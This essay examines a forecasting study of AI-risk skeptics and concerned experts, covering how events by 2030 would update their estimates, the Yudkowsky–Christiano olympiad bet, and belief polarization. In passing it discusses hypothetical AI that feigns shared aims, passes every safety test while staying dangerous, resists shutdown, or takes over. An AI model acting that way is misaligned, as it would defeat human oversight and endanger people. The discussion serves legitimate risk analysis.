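A person whose estimate barely moves in discussion can still change their mind quickly when something happens. If you had argued about the cardsharp's coin for a month without tossing it, you would have heard every reason to expect heads or tails, and further argument would be unlikely to shift you from 50%. Five heads in a row would still take you to 86%. Hours of discussion can make an estimate resilient to more discussion, but they don't make it resilient to new tosses the way 90 earlier tosses would.

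Several participants fit this description. A positive finding from the evaluators would have made Kim 250 times more worried and raised Gus's estimate from 0.5% to 5%. Both had listened to the case for concern for weeks and remained skeptical. Their low estimates therefore didn't rest on evidence too strong for anything in this decade to outweigh.

Some of the concerned changed their estimates in the same way during the study. One halved their estimate, from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to AI risk had made a slowdown or a halt to research seem more likely. Two months of news shouldn't halve an estimate that rests on a great deal of evidence, unless the news is very surprising. Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the concerned often didn't expect particular AI policies to change their estimates much, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially that spring because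 policymakers had started paying attention. If people underestimate how much they will react, the changes they predicted may be too small.

The effects of argument and events can't be perfectly separated, because discussion can bring up new facts. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of human species dying out after *Homo sapiens* appeared was less bleak than they had thought. Another went from 65% to 55% after forum discussions and quick forecasts drew their attention to ways that AI could take over without killing everyone. Both had learned of something they hadn't properly taken into account, rather than just hearing a familiar argument again.

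Other participants would barely have moved for either reason. Blake discussed the risk at length with the other camp and would hardly have reacted to the evaluators' finding. Blake might have had a great deal of evidence, like Mark, or been guessing, like Nina. We can't tell which from the small change, because Blake didn't consider the finding very relevant.

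## Would the events of this decade tell the two views apart?

Blake may have been right, and what happens by 2030 may have little bearing on 2100. We can work out from the participants' answers how relevant they thought each event was.

### How relevant is an event?

The likelihood ratio of an event is the chance of seeing it if the catastrophe is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, tells you to multiply your old odds by this ratio to get your new odds. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for likelihood ratios, but we can calculate one from anyone's answers:

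likelihood ratio = odds of catastrophe after the event ÷ odds before it.

Riley, for example, would drop from 30% to 15% if three of the five named researchers halved their estimates. Riley's odds would fall from 0.43 to 0.18, a ratio of 0.41. To be consistent, Riley must think there is a 24% chance of that happening if no catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if one is.

The table shows the same calculation for four events, using each group's starting median and its median estimate after the event. A ratio above 1 means more worry, and below 1 means less.

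| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year or more | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 1.2 | 10 |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A war would add 15 points to the concerned group's median and only a tenth of a point to the skeptics', but the ratio is the same for both. The two groups seem to agree about how strong this evidence would be and differ only in their initial estimates. They disagree much more about the alignment solution and the superforecasters.

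Ratios near 1 can mislead because they compare group medians rather than one person's beliefs. On the question about AI writing bug-free code, the concerned group's median is 25% both at the start and after the event, a ratio of 1. But only five of the concerned answered, and at least four of them would have become more worried. Those five probably started below the group's median, since their own median without such an AI works out to 16%. The skeptics' medians give a ratio of 1.2, although most skeptics wouldn't have changed their estimates.

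An event people already expect also can't alarm them much. Someone who thinks the coding milestone is 70% likely can't coherently raise their risk estimate by more than a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, when it is reached. A skeptic's estimate of 0.1% could rise to at most 0.14%. Missing the milestone could be much more informative.

### Agreeing about the event, or thinking it irrelevant

People often confuse two reasons why an event might do nothing to settle the dispute. The camps might give the event the same probability, or they might think it has no bearing on catastrophe.

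The two camps nearly agree on the coding question, with the concerned giving the milestone a 65% chance and the other camp 70%. Suppose an onlooker trusts both camps equally and wants to know which has the better picture of AI. The relevant likelihood ratio is the concerned camp's probability divided by the other's, or 0.93, so the milestone would lower the onlooker's trust in the concerned only from 50% to 48%. Either camp could still learn something about catastrophe from the milestone, and most of the concerned who answered expected to.

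By contrast, the concerned gave a 65% chance that four peer-reviewed papers on convergent subgoals would appear, and the skeptics gave 14%, a ratio of 4.6. If the papers appeared, the same onlooker should put 82% on the concerned view and 18% on the skeptical one. If they didn't, the onlooker should favor the skeptics by a factor of about 2.5. Yet this was one of the six questions with no value for either group's median. So was the one about a legal requirement to test AI models, which the concerned put at 80% and the skeptics at 10%.

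It is a little odd to disagree so much about an event and still expect to learn nothing from it. A skeptic's 0.1% risk estimate might come entirely from a 0.4% chance that the concerned are right, in which case the risk is 25%. If this skeptic treats the papers as a test of the two views, their appearance should raise the 0.4% to about 1.8%, and the risk estimate to about 0.46%, more than four times what it was. Yet six of the ten skeptics who answered said the papers' appearance would make no difference.

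They may have had a good reason, because if such papers are easy to produce, as Ume thought, a person could forecast them badly and still be right about catastrophe. Gus had already reviewed one paper that made this claim and expected more, but thought people would respond by not trusting AI to act on its own. The medians also don't show that a minority in each camp would have moved toward the other. Four skeptics would have become more worried, and three of the eight people in the concerned camp would have become less worried.

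Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust a camp's estimate for 2100 if that camp turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030. That depends on whether the camp based both forecasts on the same beliefs. A camp that correctly expected rapid progress has earned some trust on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but perhaps very little on whether such AI would want to harm anyone.

### Why early evidence may be weak

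The period from the study to 2030 covers less than a tenth of the time to 2100, and evidence about one date is weaker evidence about a later one if much could change in between. Suppose an observation in 2030 has an 80% chance of appearing if AI is already hard to control and a 20% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that if AI is hard to control in 2060, there is a 70% chance that it was already hard to control in 2030, and if it is easy to control in 2060, a 30% chance. The observation then has a 62% chance of appearing if AI is hard to control in 2060 and a 38% chance if it is easy, so its likelihood ratio for 2060 is only 1.6. Another thirty years on the same terms would reduce the ratio to 1.2. These numbers are invented, but any such chain of uncertain links weakens the evidence.

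How much this matters depends on when someone expects the danger. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers ran a longer-term survey, in which they asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics, three of whom said "never". The skeptics expected AI to beat humans at most cognitive work this century, but they argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that society might not use the technology widely. They gave a median 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned.

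The survey also asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a collapse in the median country's well-being, then 5.7 out of 10, to below 4.

| When one of these harms first comes | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

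Over a thousand years, the concerned put the chance of severe harm at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. (These are medians of separate answers, so the skeptics' column doesn't add up to 100%.) On the study's main question, the two camps differed by a factor of 250. Most of the convergence comes from including milder disasters, which reduces that factor to less than 5 even before 2100. The rest comes from looking further ahead.

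Still, the survey helps explain why the skeptics expected to learn so little by 2030. They put most of the danger after 2100, so they would expect a fairly quiet 2020s whether or not AI eventually does terrible harm. James, a skeptic, said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". Evidence about the concerned group's view should come much sooner. If humans are still firmly in charge in 2060, 15 years after the concerned group's median date, that should count heavily against the group's view. But 2060 is three decades after nearly all of the study's questions resolve.

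Both camps also had reasons to think that the danger begins only above some level of ability that AI hadn't reached. Stella, one of the concerned, argued that a system trained on human data might copy human behavior in familiar situations without thinking as humans do, and then act very differently in new ones. If so, today's models would be likely to behave well whether or not later ones would be dangerous. Gus, from the other camp, thought AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs before it had anything like a will of its own, so he saw better pattern matching as little evidence of whether it would develop one. Few participants dismissed this decade's evidence entirely, however. The concerned, for example, expected to become slightly less worried if evaluators found no dangerous abilities by 2030.

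### When one event points both ways

Economic growth is a common proxy for the power of AI, but participants found it hard to interpret. Four of the eight concerned participants who answered, and seven of the nine skeptics, wouldn't have changed their estimates if US growth averaged 4% or more. Some pointed out that the country had grown that fast in the late 1990s, so it could do so again without remarkable AI. One participant noted that big economic gains from AI could be a good sign, because the systems were controllable enough to be useful, or a bad one, because they were more capable. When someone can't tell which consideration is stronger, the likelihood ratio is near 1.

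The researchers also asked about a much more dramatic event, a year by 2070 in which the world economy grows at least 15% beyond its previous peak. The concerned group put the probability at 43% and the skeptics at 2%, and every skeptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's. But of the 22 participants, ten said such a year would make them more worried, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Among the concerned, five said more worried and six said less.

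Two of them interpreted the event in opposite ways. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and AI capable of ending the world would have a lot in common, and would have gone from 30% to 60%. Stella noticed that the question counted only production by AI under human control, so growth on this scale would mean that people had managed to control very powerful systems. Stella would have dropped from 10% to 1%. Their likelihood ratios are 3.5 and 0.09. The event would leave them 59 points apart instead of 20. If it didn't happen, they would be only six points apart, and Stella would be the more worried.

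Another reason, Xander's, was that people can only observe such a year if they survive it. After living through it, Xander would have lowered the estimate from 35% to about 25%.

In this case the opposite effects cancel out across the group, but not within each person. For the concerned, the growth question was more informative than any question that resolves by 2030, at 8.9% of the maximum for the median participant. An outsider who didn't know whether to believe Vincent or Stella would learn much less from the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people who debate whether AI will cause explosive growth should spend more time on what such growth would mean for the risk. That seems right, because a bet on growth alone wouldn't settle the disagreement between Vincent and Stella.

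### The search for a bet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already run into this problem in November 2021, when they looked for bets that would show whose picture of AI progress was better. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the five people named in the study's question, was also worried but expected a more gradual transition, in which AI visibly transforms the economy first.

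Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as average programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion being spent on training a single model, and the world economy doubling over some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the salaries, and thought $10 trillion would be spent on training a model only after humanity had faced the main danger. He was willing to bet on growth, and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and then he would have no use for the money.

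Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could make a surprising prediction too. Christiano (2022) reported in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that they couldn't find any clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

Christiano and Yudkowsky found a testable disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. If Yudkowsky's chance was exactly 16%, a gold medal would favor his view by a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit, while no gold medal would favor Christiano's by 92/84, or about 1.1.

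Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of at most a little over 2. But he thought the result would provide little evidence about the deeper disagreements. Few people had invested in AI theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and the two men were hopeful about similar methods.

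In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. People first had to work out whether this counted for the bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while the contest's deadline was earlier. On the page of a public prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had called this the largest point of confusion. The market eventually resolved to yes, with his agreement.

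Yudkowsky won, and an onlooker who had trusted the two equally should have moved to about two to one in his favor, though even that may be too large a shift. When a commenter objected to updating that much, Christiano agreed that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought carefully about the contest and that it would be reasonable not to update much. After the result, another commenter admitted losing track of which underlying views had led to the disagreement.

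The 2022 forecasting tournament had also included a question about the contest. The experts expected the first gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. The experts were closer, but the result came much earlier than either group expected, so it does less to separate them than a result that surprised only one group would have.

A single bet like this is weak evidence, but many together could be strong evidence. Christiano wished he and Yudkowsky had more bets. Ten independent wins at the same odds would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 1,024. Even ten events with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 each would multiply a person's odds of catastrophe by almost 14, enough to take a skeptic from 0.1% to about 1.4% and a concerned participant from 25% to 82%. These figures assume that the events are independent and all favor the same view. AI milestones tend to arrive together,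 so ten of them may count as only two or three independent ones. Still, the decade's events could together matter a good deal, even if no single event does.

### Is a view that survives every early event unfalsifiable?

A critic might object that if neither a calm decade nor an alarming one could count against a person's estimate, the estimate looks more like an article of faith than a forecast.

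Most participants named early events that would count against their own view. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 9% after an enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months, and to 8% if researchers showed, both in theory and in testing, that a capable language model would never describe violence. The skeptics' median would rise at least tenfold if an AI swung a democratic election on its own initiative. These answers are public and specific, so anyone can check whether the participants update as they said they would.

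But the participants also thought most of these events were very unlikely, which makes them weak tests. Suppose one person held the concerned group's median views about a theoretical solution to alignment. They would give it a 5% chance of appearing by 2030, and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2% if it did. If no solution appeared by 2030, their estimate should rise only to 26.2%. They had already thought this outcome 95% likely, so it should add almost no support for their view.

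The same rule gives a way to check whether someone is using "undiagnostic" as an excuse. If an event is equally likely with and without a coming catastrophe, then its absence is equally likely too. So someone who says that years without an AI disaster are no comfort at all can't treat a disaster as strong confirmation. The same applies to someone who would dismiss a disaster but takes comfort from its absence. The two reactions can differ in size, since a rare event can move an estimate a lot while its absence moves it slightly, but if either one moves the estimate, the other must too.

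A vague forecast can also lose credibility relative to a precise one. If one person says an outcome could go either way and another gives it 90%, the odds shift toward the second person's view by a factor of 1.8 if it happens, and toward the first's by a factor of 5 if it doesn't. Christiano accepted a version of this before the Olympiad result. He thought he knew enough about the near future to be surprised by a gold medal, so a gold medal would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. He didn't expect any of the bets to refute a whole worldview, because in his experience a worldview usually ends up only "modestly undermined".

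However, the critic is right that if events between 2023 and 2030 are poor evidence about 2100, events before 2023 are probably even poorer evidence, because they are further from 2100 and involved weaker systems. People who find the events of this decade irrelevant can't also claim that their confidence comes from AI's record so far. Their estimates of 0.1% or 25% must rest mostly on other things, such as general beliefs about how technology develops, how often disasters happen, and how far to trust a long argument.

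## Do the camps read the same evidence through different worldviews?

The camps did disagree about general matters like these. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that arguments about AI often turned into arguments about how the world works and which kinds of evidence to trust.

### What has to go wrong, and what has to go right

Skeptics usually treated extinction as the outcome that requires a long chain of events. Someone has to build a very capable AI, the AI has to want something incompatible with human survival, people have to fail to stop it, and it has to be able to kill everyone. If each step has an 18% chance, the chance of extinction is about 0.1%. The concerned tended to think survival requires several things to go right. Researchers have to learn how to control such systems, companies have to apply that knowledge, and governments have to restrain anyone who doesn't. If each step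 has a 91% chance, there is a 25% chance that at least one fails. These percentages are invented, but fairly moderate guesses like them can produce either camp's median. Teshi, one of the concerned, called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

A consistent person should get the same answer either way, because the chances of catastrophe and survival add up to 100%. But both calculations go wrong if people treat the steps as independent. If a very capable AI would make each of the other three steps 50% likely, the skeptics' chain gives 2.25% instead of 0.1%. A society careful enough to get one safeguard right would probably get the others right too. If all three safeguards succeed or fail together, the concerned chain gives 9% instead of 25%.

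Both chains also leave out futures that nobody has thought of. Blake spent much of a call discussing this with Wesley, one of the concerned. Wesley attributed 95% of the danger to two unsolved technical problems: supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and detecting AI that only pretends to share people's aims. Wesley expected things to be fine if researchers solved them and gave humanity about even odds if they didn't. Blake agreed that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and guessed that the search for better ones would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley couldn't see how anyone could believe all this and still put the risk at about one in a thousand.

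The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million possibilities that neither of them had imagined, and Blake thought that might be fair. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" He saw no reason to assume that nearly all the unforeseen outcomes would be good, since most random rearrangements of the world's atoms contain no humans. This is a strong reply to someone who claims to know nothing about the future. But Blake could answer that people aren't starting from random atoms and have already lived through many changes that nobody foresaw.

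Whether that history is relevant depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster compares a new one to. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for so long, while the concerned thought it was that humans would keep surviving alongside something smarter. They also drew opposite lessons from how humans treat other species. The concerned pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, while Blake pointed out that nobody has tried to kill every cockroach.

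They also disagreed about theoretical arguments. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to distrust them, and Blake thought theories usually fail in reality unless something like mathematics supports them. Wesley thought the case for concern was short: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they seem to be making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

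James, a skeptic, gave a low estimate partly because AI safety researchers gave high ones, reasoning that worried people take precautions. The concerned camp doubted that the precautions would be enough, and Riley cited governments' poor record on nuclear weapons and climate change.

### Whose change of mind would count?

The camps' scores reflect their different views about whom to trust. The table gives each group's median percent of maximum for three questions, including the two questions about peers that topped the groups' lists.

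| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Does the median superforecaster put AI extinction at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Do experts agree on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem? | 1.51% | 0.01% |

The skeptics' second-best question also relied on superforecasters, who would judge whether a technology capable of causing human extinction was likely to exist by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of good evidence, rather than trying to copy their peers. The median skeptic didn't treat a change of mind by alignment researchers the same way.

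If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that alignment had been solved, that group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%. The skeptics' median would not change, though seven of the ten skeptics who answered would become slightly less worried. Because the concerned group would choose the experts, a skeptic could reasonably treat their agreement as information about the other camp's opinions.

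Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about the five researchers was the worst for bringing the camps together. They expect it to widen the disagreement by about 10% for the median pair, Riley and a skeptic called Claire, who put the risk at 0.0000001%. Claire's estimate wouldn't move, so only Riley's would change the gap. The 10% figure is based on a chance of just under 5% that the researchers halve their estimates, which is a compromise between Riley's 20% and Claire's 1%. If they used Riley's 20% instead, the expected gap would stay at exactly 30 points. So the predicted widening comes from Claire's confidence that the researchers won't halve their estimates.

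*Scientific Polarization* (2017) models this kind of distrust. Each person discounts evidence more heavily the further its source's beliefs are from their own. If people beyond some distance have no influence on each other, the group can split permanently. If they keep even a little influence, the split isn't strictly stable, but it may last so long that it is effectively permanent. The median skeptic's zero for alignment researchers resembles the case with no influence. Gus distrusted them because "they seem to think very differently to me", so the disagreement itself gave him a reason to ignore evidence from them that might reduce it.

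### When the same evidence leaves people apart

Two people can see the same evidence, reason well, and still change their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

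This can happen only if a background belief affects how people read the evidence, as the belief about who has white does here. If Alice and Bob agreed on how probable the position was under each answer, they would have to move the same way, however far apart they started. Even when background beliefs do matter, people don't usually move apart. When Jern and colleagues tried random probabilities in three arrangements of this kind, people with opposing beliefs grew further apart in about 5% to 12% of cases.

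Jern and colleagues apply the idea to a 1991 experiment on nuclear power. Supporters and opponents read the same description of a real breakdown that did no serious harm because the plant contained it. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents more certain that it's unsafe. Both reactions could be reasonable if supporters expect breakdowns in any plant and care only about containing them, while opponents think a safe plant wouldn't break down. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the readers reasoned this way, only that the results can't rule it out.

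An AI incident that someone stopped in time could divide people similarly. But some of the clearest splits in the 2023 study were within a camp. Vincent and Stella were both in the concerned camp, yet they would have drawn opposite conclusions from explosive growth. On the evaluator question, nine of the eleven skeptics and eight of the eleven concerned participants would have become more worried after a positive finding. The camps differed much more in how far their estimates would move than in which direction they would move.

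In theory, enough evidence will still bring the camps together eventually, provided that every possible state of the world leads to different evidence and nobody has ruled out the true one in advance. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, describes an exception that Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz published in 2016. If people are uncertain how probable each observation is under each hypothesis, they can go on disagreeing even after infinitely many observations. Even a vanishingly small uncertainty of this kind can leave a substantial disagreement.

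Suppose AI passes every safety test for decades. Dangerous AI might be clumsy and fail some of the tests, or careful and pass them all. If a concerned person's 25% consists of 10 points for clumsy AI and 15 for careful AI, the perfect record rules out the clumsy kind and lowers the estimate to 15/(15 + 75), or 16.7%. If a skeptic's 0.1% consists of 0.09 points for clumsy AI and 0.01 for careful AI, the same record lowers the skeptic's estimate to 0.01%. The remaining gap of almost 17 points comes from their different starting beliefs, but it lasts only because careful AI and safe AI would both pass every test, so further passes can't narrow it.

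A difference in worldview doesn't justify every kind of drift. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst notes that under standard Bayesian assumptions, the averaging rule holds whatever your background beliefs and whomever you trust, so it is irrational to expect your own beliefs to move in a predictable direction. Dorst thinks such movement can be rational, but only if we give up those assumptions. We can't use the 2023 answers to test for predictable drift, because the researchers calculated some of them with the same rule.

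### How much weight should a skeptic give the other view?

As with the papers on convergent subgoals, a skeptic who gives the concerned worldview some chance of being right should raise that chance after a surprising event. Take an invented skeptic who gives a 1% chance that the concerned have the right picture of AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 25% on the concerned picture and 0.1% on the skeptical one. The skeptic's overall estimate should be

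0.01 × 25% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.35%.

Suppose evaluators then find the abilities described in the 2023 question. The concerned picture gave this a 25% chance and the skeptical one 1%. The skeptic should now give the concerned picture a weight of

(0.01 × 0.25) / (0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 20%,

which raises the risk estimate to about 5%. If the evaluators find nothing, it falls only to 0.29%.

In the study, the median skeptic would have moved to 1%, rather than 5%. To reach 1% this way, someone would have to start by giving the concerned picture a weight of about 0.15%, or one chance in 670. This figure roughly illustrates the confidence needed, but it doesn't measure what any skeptic believed.

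A skeptic might try to justify so low a weight by pointing to a long record of mistaken predictions of disaster. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n failures. The chance would be 1.9% after 50 failed predictions, and it would take about 665 to reach 0.15%. The predictions would also have to be comparable, and it's hard to believe that history contains hundreds of cases in which well-informed specialists made a similar argument about a technology more capable than people.

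Specific objections could lower the skeptic's estimate from 1.9% to 0.15%, but only if they amounted to evidence about 13 times as probable if the concerned picture is wrong as if it is right. Some people might think the difficulty of killing everyone is evidence that strong. But many informed people know this objection and still disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A skeptic who gave that figure a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise saw no risk, would already be at 0.15%.

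But the skeptics' answer of 1% may have other explanations. They might have given the concerned picture more weight but expected the finding to be weaker evidence for it. James thought AI might meet the criteria "only barely", and that a positive result would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Real people also consider more than two pictures, and the finding might lead a skeptic to one in which AI is moderately dangerous. Even so, 0.15% seems too low for someone whose main objection is a general distrust of theory, because such distrust rarely justifies that much confidence.

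By the same calculation, the concerned should change their estimates less. Suppose one of them gives the skeptical picture a weight of 10%, and so starts at 22.5%. If the evaluators find nothing, the estimate should fall only to 21.8%, because that result has a 99% chance if the skeptical picture is right and a 75% chance if the concerned one is, a likelihood ratio of just 1.3. The concerned could therefore take the skeptics quite seriously and still barely lower their estimates when the evaluators find nothing.

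### Beliefs that come in clusters

If people have general worldviews about AI, their answers to separate questions about it should tend to correlate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found this pattern among 111 AI experts. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always turn it off and that others overstate catastrophic risks. In a second cluster of beliefs, advanced AI was seen as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Field counted correlations as low as 0.25, so the clusters are fairly loose.

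The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Overall, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind the 2023 question on convergent subgoals, or had only heard the name. Unfamiliarity may not explain the skepticism, though, because the 2023 skeptics had studied the idea and remained skeptical. People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the few safety researchers who did came from one fellowship program, so we can't use the survey to estimate how common each cluster is.

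Clusters can also push people further apart. In an example from Danenberg, a liberal gives a 62.5% chance that the liberal policy is best on the economy, and the same on immigration. A conservative gives 37.5% to each. They then learn that the liberal policy is best on both issues or on neither, but not which. The liberal had thought "both" three times as likely as "neither", so they move to 75% on each issue. The conservative moves to 25%. Similarly, two people could grow further apart about AI just by learning that having goals and resisting shutdown go together in AI systems. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a model by Freeborn in which people split into clusters even though they agree on how the questions are connected and how reliable the evidence is.

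A larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), looked at arguments rather than survey answers. It used language models to extract guests' reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, many of them with AI researchers. The study formed over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, each from two different speakers, and looked for the basic points on which each pair conflicted. About 40% of these points were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were about current facts and 11% were about values. Koçak and colleagues summarize the debate as "design versus emergence", the question of whether AI is an artifact that its makers can control or a process that can surprise them.

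That fits the 2023 study, in which both camps thought extinction would be terrible and disagreed about what would lead to it. But the study's categories don't include rules about which evidence to trust, so disagreements about those rules have to be classed as something else. In one pair, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance. The study classes their disagreement about whether that history applies to AI as a factual one, but it could equally be a dispute about reference classes.

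Another limit of the method is that about three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the language models had to infer, although two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The study also covers what people argued on a podcast, which may not be what originally convinced them.

### Is "worldview" just another name for the disagreement?

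If the only evidence for a person's worldview is their estimate of AI risk, the worldview can't explain the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the camps' worldviews mainly from what participants said about AI. They argue that people who disagreed only about AI would have changed their minds when they learned new facts. But they also report that participants learned few new facts about AI's future from the discussions.

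A general worldview should also affect opinions about other subjects, and there is some evidence that it does. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. But the difference was much larger for AI, where the experts' median of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. A general difference in outlook might explain part of the gap over AI, but probably not most of it. Even the part it seems to explain could have another cause, since people who already fear a particular disaster may be more likely to become experts on it.

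A more convincing test would be to ask people how far they trust long theoretical arguments in subjects unrelated to AI, then check whether their answers predict their AI estimates. The 2023 study didn't do this. If the answers did predict the estimates, the worldview explanation would be more than a restatement of the disagreement, though the result wouldn't show whether people got their worldviews from experience, professional training or social pressure.

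## Are the two camps entrenched?

When people call the other side stubborn, they usually mean that something other than evidence keeps it from changing its mind. Rosenberg and colleagues mention "potentially non-epistemic factors" as one possible reason why so much discussion changed so little, but they didn't test for them. A test would need a definition of entrenchment that doesn't include everyone who doesn't change their mind.

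An entrenched person discounts evidence because they dislike the conclusion it supports. Discounting evidence because it is surprising is different, and often right. It makes sense to check a thermometer that reads 45°C on a winter morning, but not one that reads 2°C. A skeptic who looks hard for flaws in an alarming test result may only be responding to surprise in the same way. To detect entrenchment, we would have to compare someone's reactions to two findings that are equally surprising and equally well supported, only one of which is unwelcome. Such pairs are hard to find, because the results that surprise a person with a firm opinion are mostly the ones they find unwelcome.

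### Motives on both sides

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can't believe whatever they like. They want reasons that would satisfy an impartial observer, but their motives affect which memories and rules of thumb they use to find those reasons. If so, knowing a lot may offer little protection against bias, since a well-informed person has more reasons to choose from.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. On their theory, people argue one-sidedly for their own views but evaluate other people's arguments fairly well. People who disagree but want the right answer should therefore do better together than alone, so it is a little surprising that the two camps got so little out of their discussions.

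Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2023 study, had earlier found in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that political experts defended failed forecasts by saying that the event almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that something unforeseeable got in the way. Any of these can be true, but experts relied on them much more after failures than after successes. Both AI camps will be able to use such defenses for a long time. Concerned people can say for decades that the harm they predict is still to come, and skeptics can respond to a serious incident by pointing out that somebody stopped it.

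Many of the concerned worked on AI risk for a living. A safety researcher who came to believe the risk was 0.1% might have to explain to colleagues and funders why the work still mattered. The superforecasters had less income at stake, but a high estimate of the risk of human extinction could have damaged their reputation for sober judgment. Outside the study, people who work for AI companies have an interest in believing that their products are safe.

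None of this shows which camp is wrong. Causation may also run the other way, since someone who already thinks AI could kill everyone has a good reason to work on the problem. Motives also affect who takes part in studies. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to join the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He also suspected that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks.

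### Four months of paid persuasion

The 2022 tournament gave participants unusually good reasons to listen to each other. It ran from June to October and involved 169 people (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Eighty were experts, 32 of them on AI and the others on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or general long-term risk. The rest were superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams, with superforecasters and experts kept apart. Next, the organizers combined the teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone estimated the chance of several kinds of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered at least some of 45 shorter-range questions. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all.

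Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. The organizers also set aside money to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for 2100, so they asked for each person's own estimate without a reward and rewarded people for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had found some support for this approach. In their experiment, members of the public who had to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the events themselves, and both did better than people with neither incentive.

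At the start of the tournament, the AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell, since the superforecasters' median also fell slightly.

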